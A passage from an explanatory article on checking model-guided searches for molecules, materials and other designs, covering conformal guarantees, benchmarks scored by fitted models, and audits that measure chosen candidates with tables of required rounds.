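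The results were weaker when the researchers had to estimate the density ratios. In a task with 78 procedures for designing RNA molecules, the error rate exceeded 10% when the threshold τ was above 0.32 (the average training molecule scored 0.28). The error rate was still well below that of using predictions alone, and the unsuccessful procedures missed the threshold only narrowly.

The guarantee covers a procedure's designs as a group. An engineer who runs an approved procedure and then builds only the design with the highest prediction has added a second search, and the guarantee doesn't apply to its result.

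*ConfHit* (2026) extends conformal guarantees to molecules from generative models and estimates the density ratios from examples. It describes each molecule by four features taken from inside the model that predicts its properties, because densities are much easier to estimate in four dimensions than in thousands. But if that model gives a strange molecule features similar to those of familiar ones, the estimated density ratio may be far too low.

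### Benchmarks with a learned scorer

Researchers comparing search methods need the true value of every design a method proposes. When they can't measure it, they sometimes score the designs with another fitted model, as Design-Bench does for superconductors. A design can then score well because that model overestimates its value, which is the kind of error the benchmark is meant to detect.

Suppose someone builds a benchmark from the grower's data and scores doses with a straight line fitted to all of them. One method searches with no limit on the dose and proposes 3. Another stays within the data and proposes 1. The benchmark scores these doses 3.17 and 1.17, which puts the first method well ahead, but the true gains are −3 and 1. Fitting the line to more data of the same kind would not correct the ranking. A scorer of a different form might, but it could make other mistakes far from the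 data.

A test function with a known formula avoids the problem, because anyone can calculate its true value at any input, however far from the training data. Shi and colleagues used such functions in their tests. But these functions may not resemble the ones that describe proteins or materials.

Complete tables of measurements are more realistic. In the three tasks that Ma and Zhao used, the scores come from 17,353 actual training runs. But a search can only choose inputs that are in the table, so tables are a poor test of what happens when a search can construct any input.

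### Measuring the chosen inputs

The most reliable check is to make and measure some of the inputs the search chooses. Ma and Zhao call this an audit. In each round, the engineer draws a fresh pool of candidates, lets the model choose one, measures only that one, and counts a failure if the prediction exceeds the measurement by more than some tolerance.

If the search fails more than 1% of the time, the chance of 299 independent rounds without a failure is less than 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So 299 successes in a row support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. Weaker claims need far fewer rounds, and allowing for one failure increases the number of rounds needed for any claim.

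| Claim, with 95% confidence | Rounds needed with no failures | Rounds needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of chosen inputs fail | 29 | 46 |
| At most 5% fail | 59 | 93 |
| At most 1% fail | 299 | 473 |

The engineer has to fix the number of rounds in advance. If she keeps going until the results look good enough, the confidence is lower than 95%.

Measuring random candidates instead of the chosen ones would take far more measurements. If the model badly overrates a share p of all candidates, the chance that the best-looking of 100 is one of them can be nearly 100p. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% among the chosen candidates would therefore require showing that p is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 random measurements without a failure.

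A model can overrate random candidates more or less often than it overrates the candidates a search chooses. Ma and Zhao fitted two linear models in the same way and found that they overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When they used each model to choose the best of 1,000 candidates, the first model's choice was never overrated and the second's always was. An audit therefore applies only to one fitted model and one way of searching, and the engineer has to repeat it after retraining the model or changing the source of candidates.

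Auditing several models brings back the selection problem. A model with a failure rate just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 rounds. If she audits ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

An audit can also test whether the model makes good choices, separately from whether its predictions are too high. In each round, the engineer measures the chosen candidate and one random candidate, and counts how often the random one is clearly better. With 120 rounds, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with regret across the three tasks and both kinds of training data. For the architectures, it was a far better guide to regret than the share of variance explained. The count works because it comes from running the search itself and uses 240 measurements, which also makes the comparison a little unfair.

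An engineer who cares about a single design should measure that design. Suppose she predicts how many hours of running time a new battery adds, and each measurement has normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 hours. With 95% confidence, one measurement gives the gain to within about 9.8 hours, and the average of nine independent measurements gives it to within about 3.3 hours. These margins need no correction for the search if she reports the new measurements whatever they turn out to be.

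The record must keep measurements separate from predictions. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a procedure records its own predictions as measurements, then certifies the worse of two candidates every time without measuring either.

The engineer also has to measure the property she cares about. Fannjiang and Listgarten explain that laboratory tests fast enough for hundreds of thousands of proteins usually measure a biased stand-in for that property, while direct tests can handle a few thousand at most. An engineer who trained a model on the fast test should check the chosen proteins with the direct one. If the relation between input and outcome may have changed, she also needs to measure under the conditions of use. The kiosk owner, for example, would have to charge €3 on some cool days to learn how many ice creams sell at that price.

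Ma and Zhao describe a case from materials science in which even the measurements were misleading. An autonomous laboratory, guided by predictions of which crystals would be stable, reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other researchers re-examined the same evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known.
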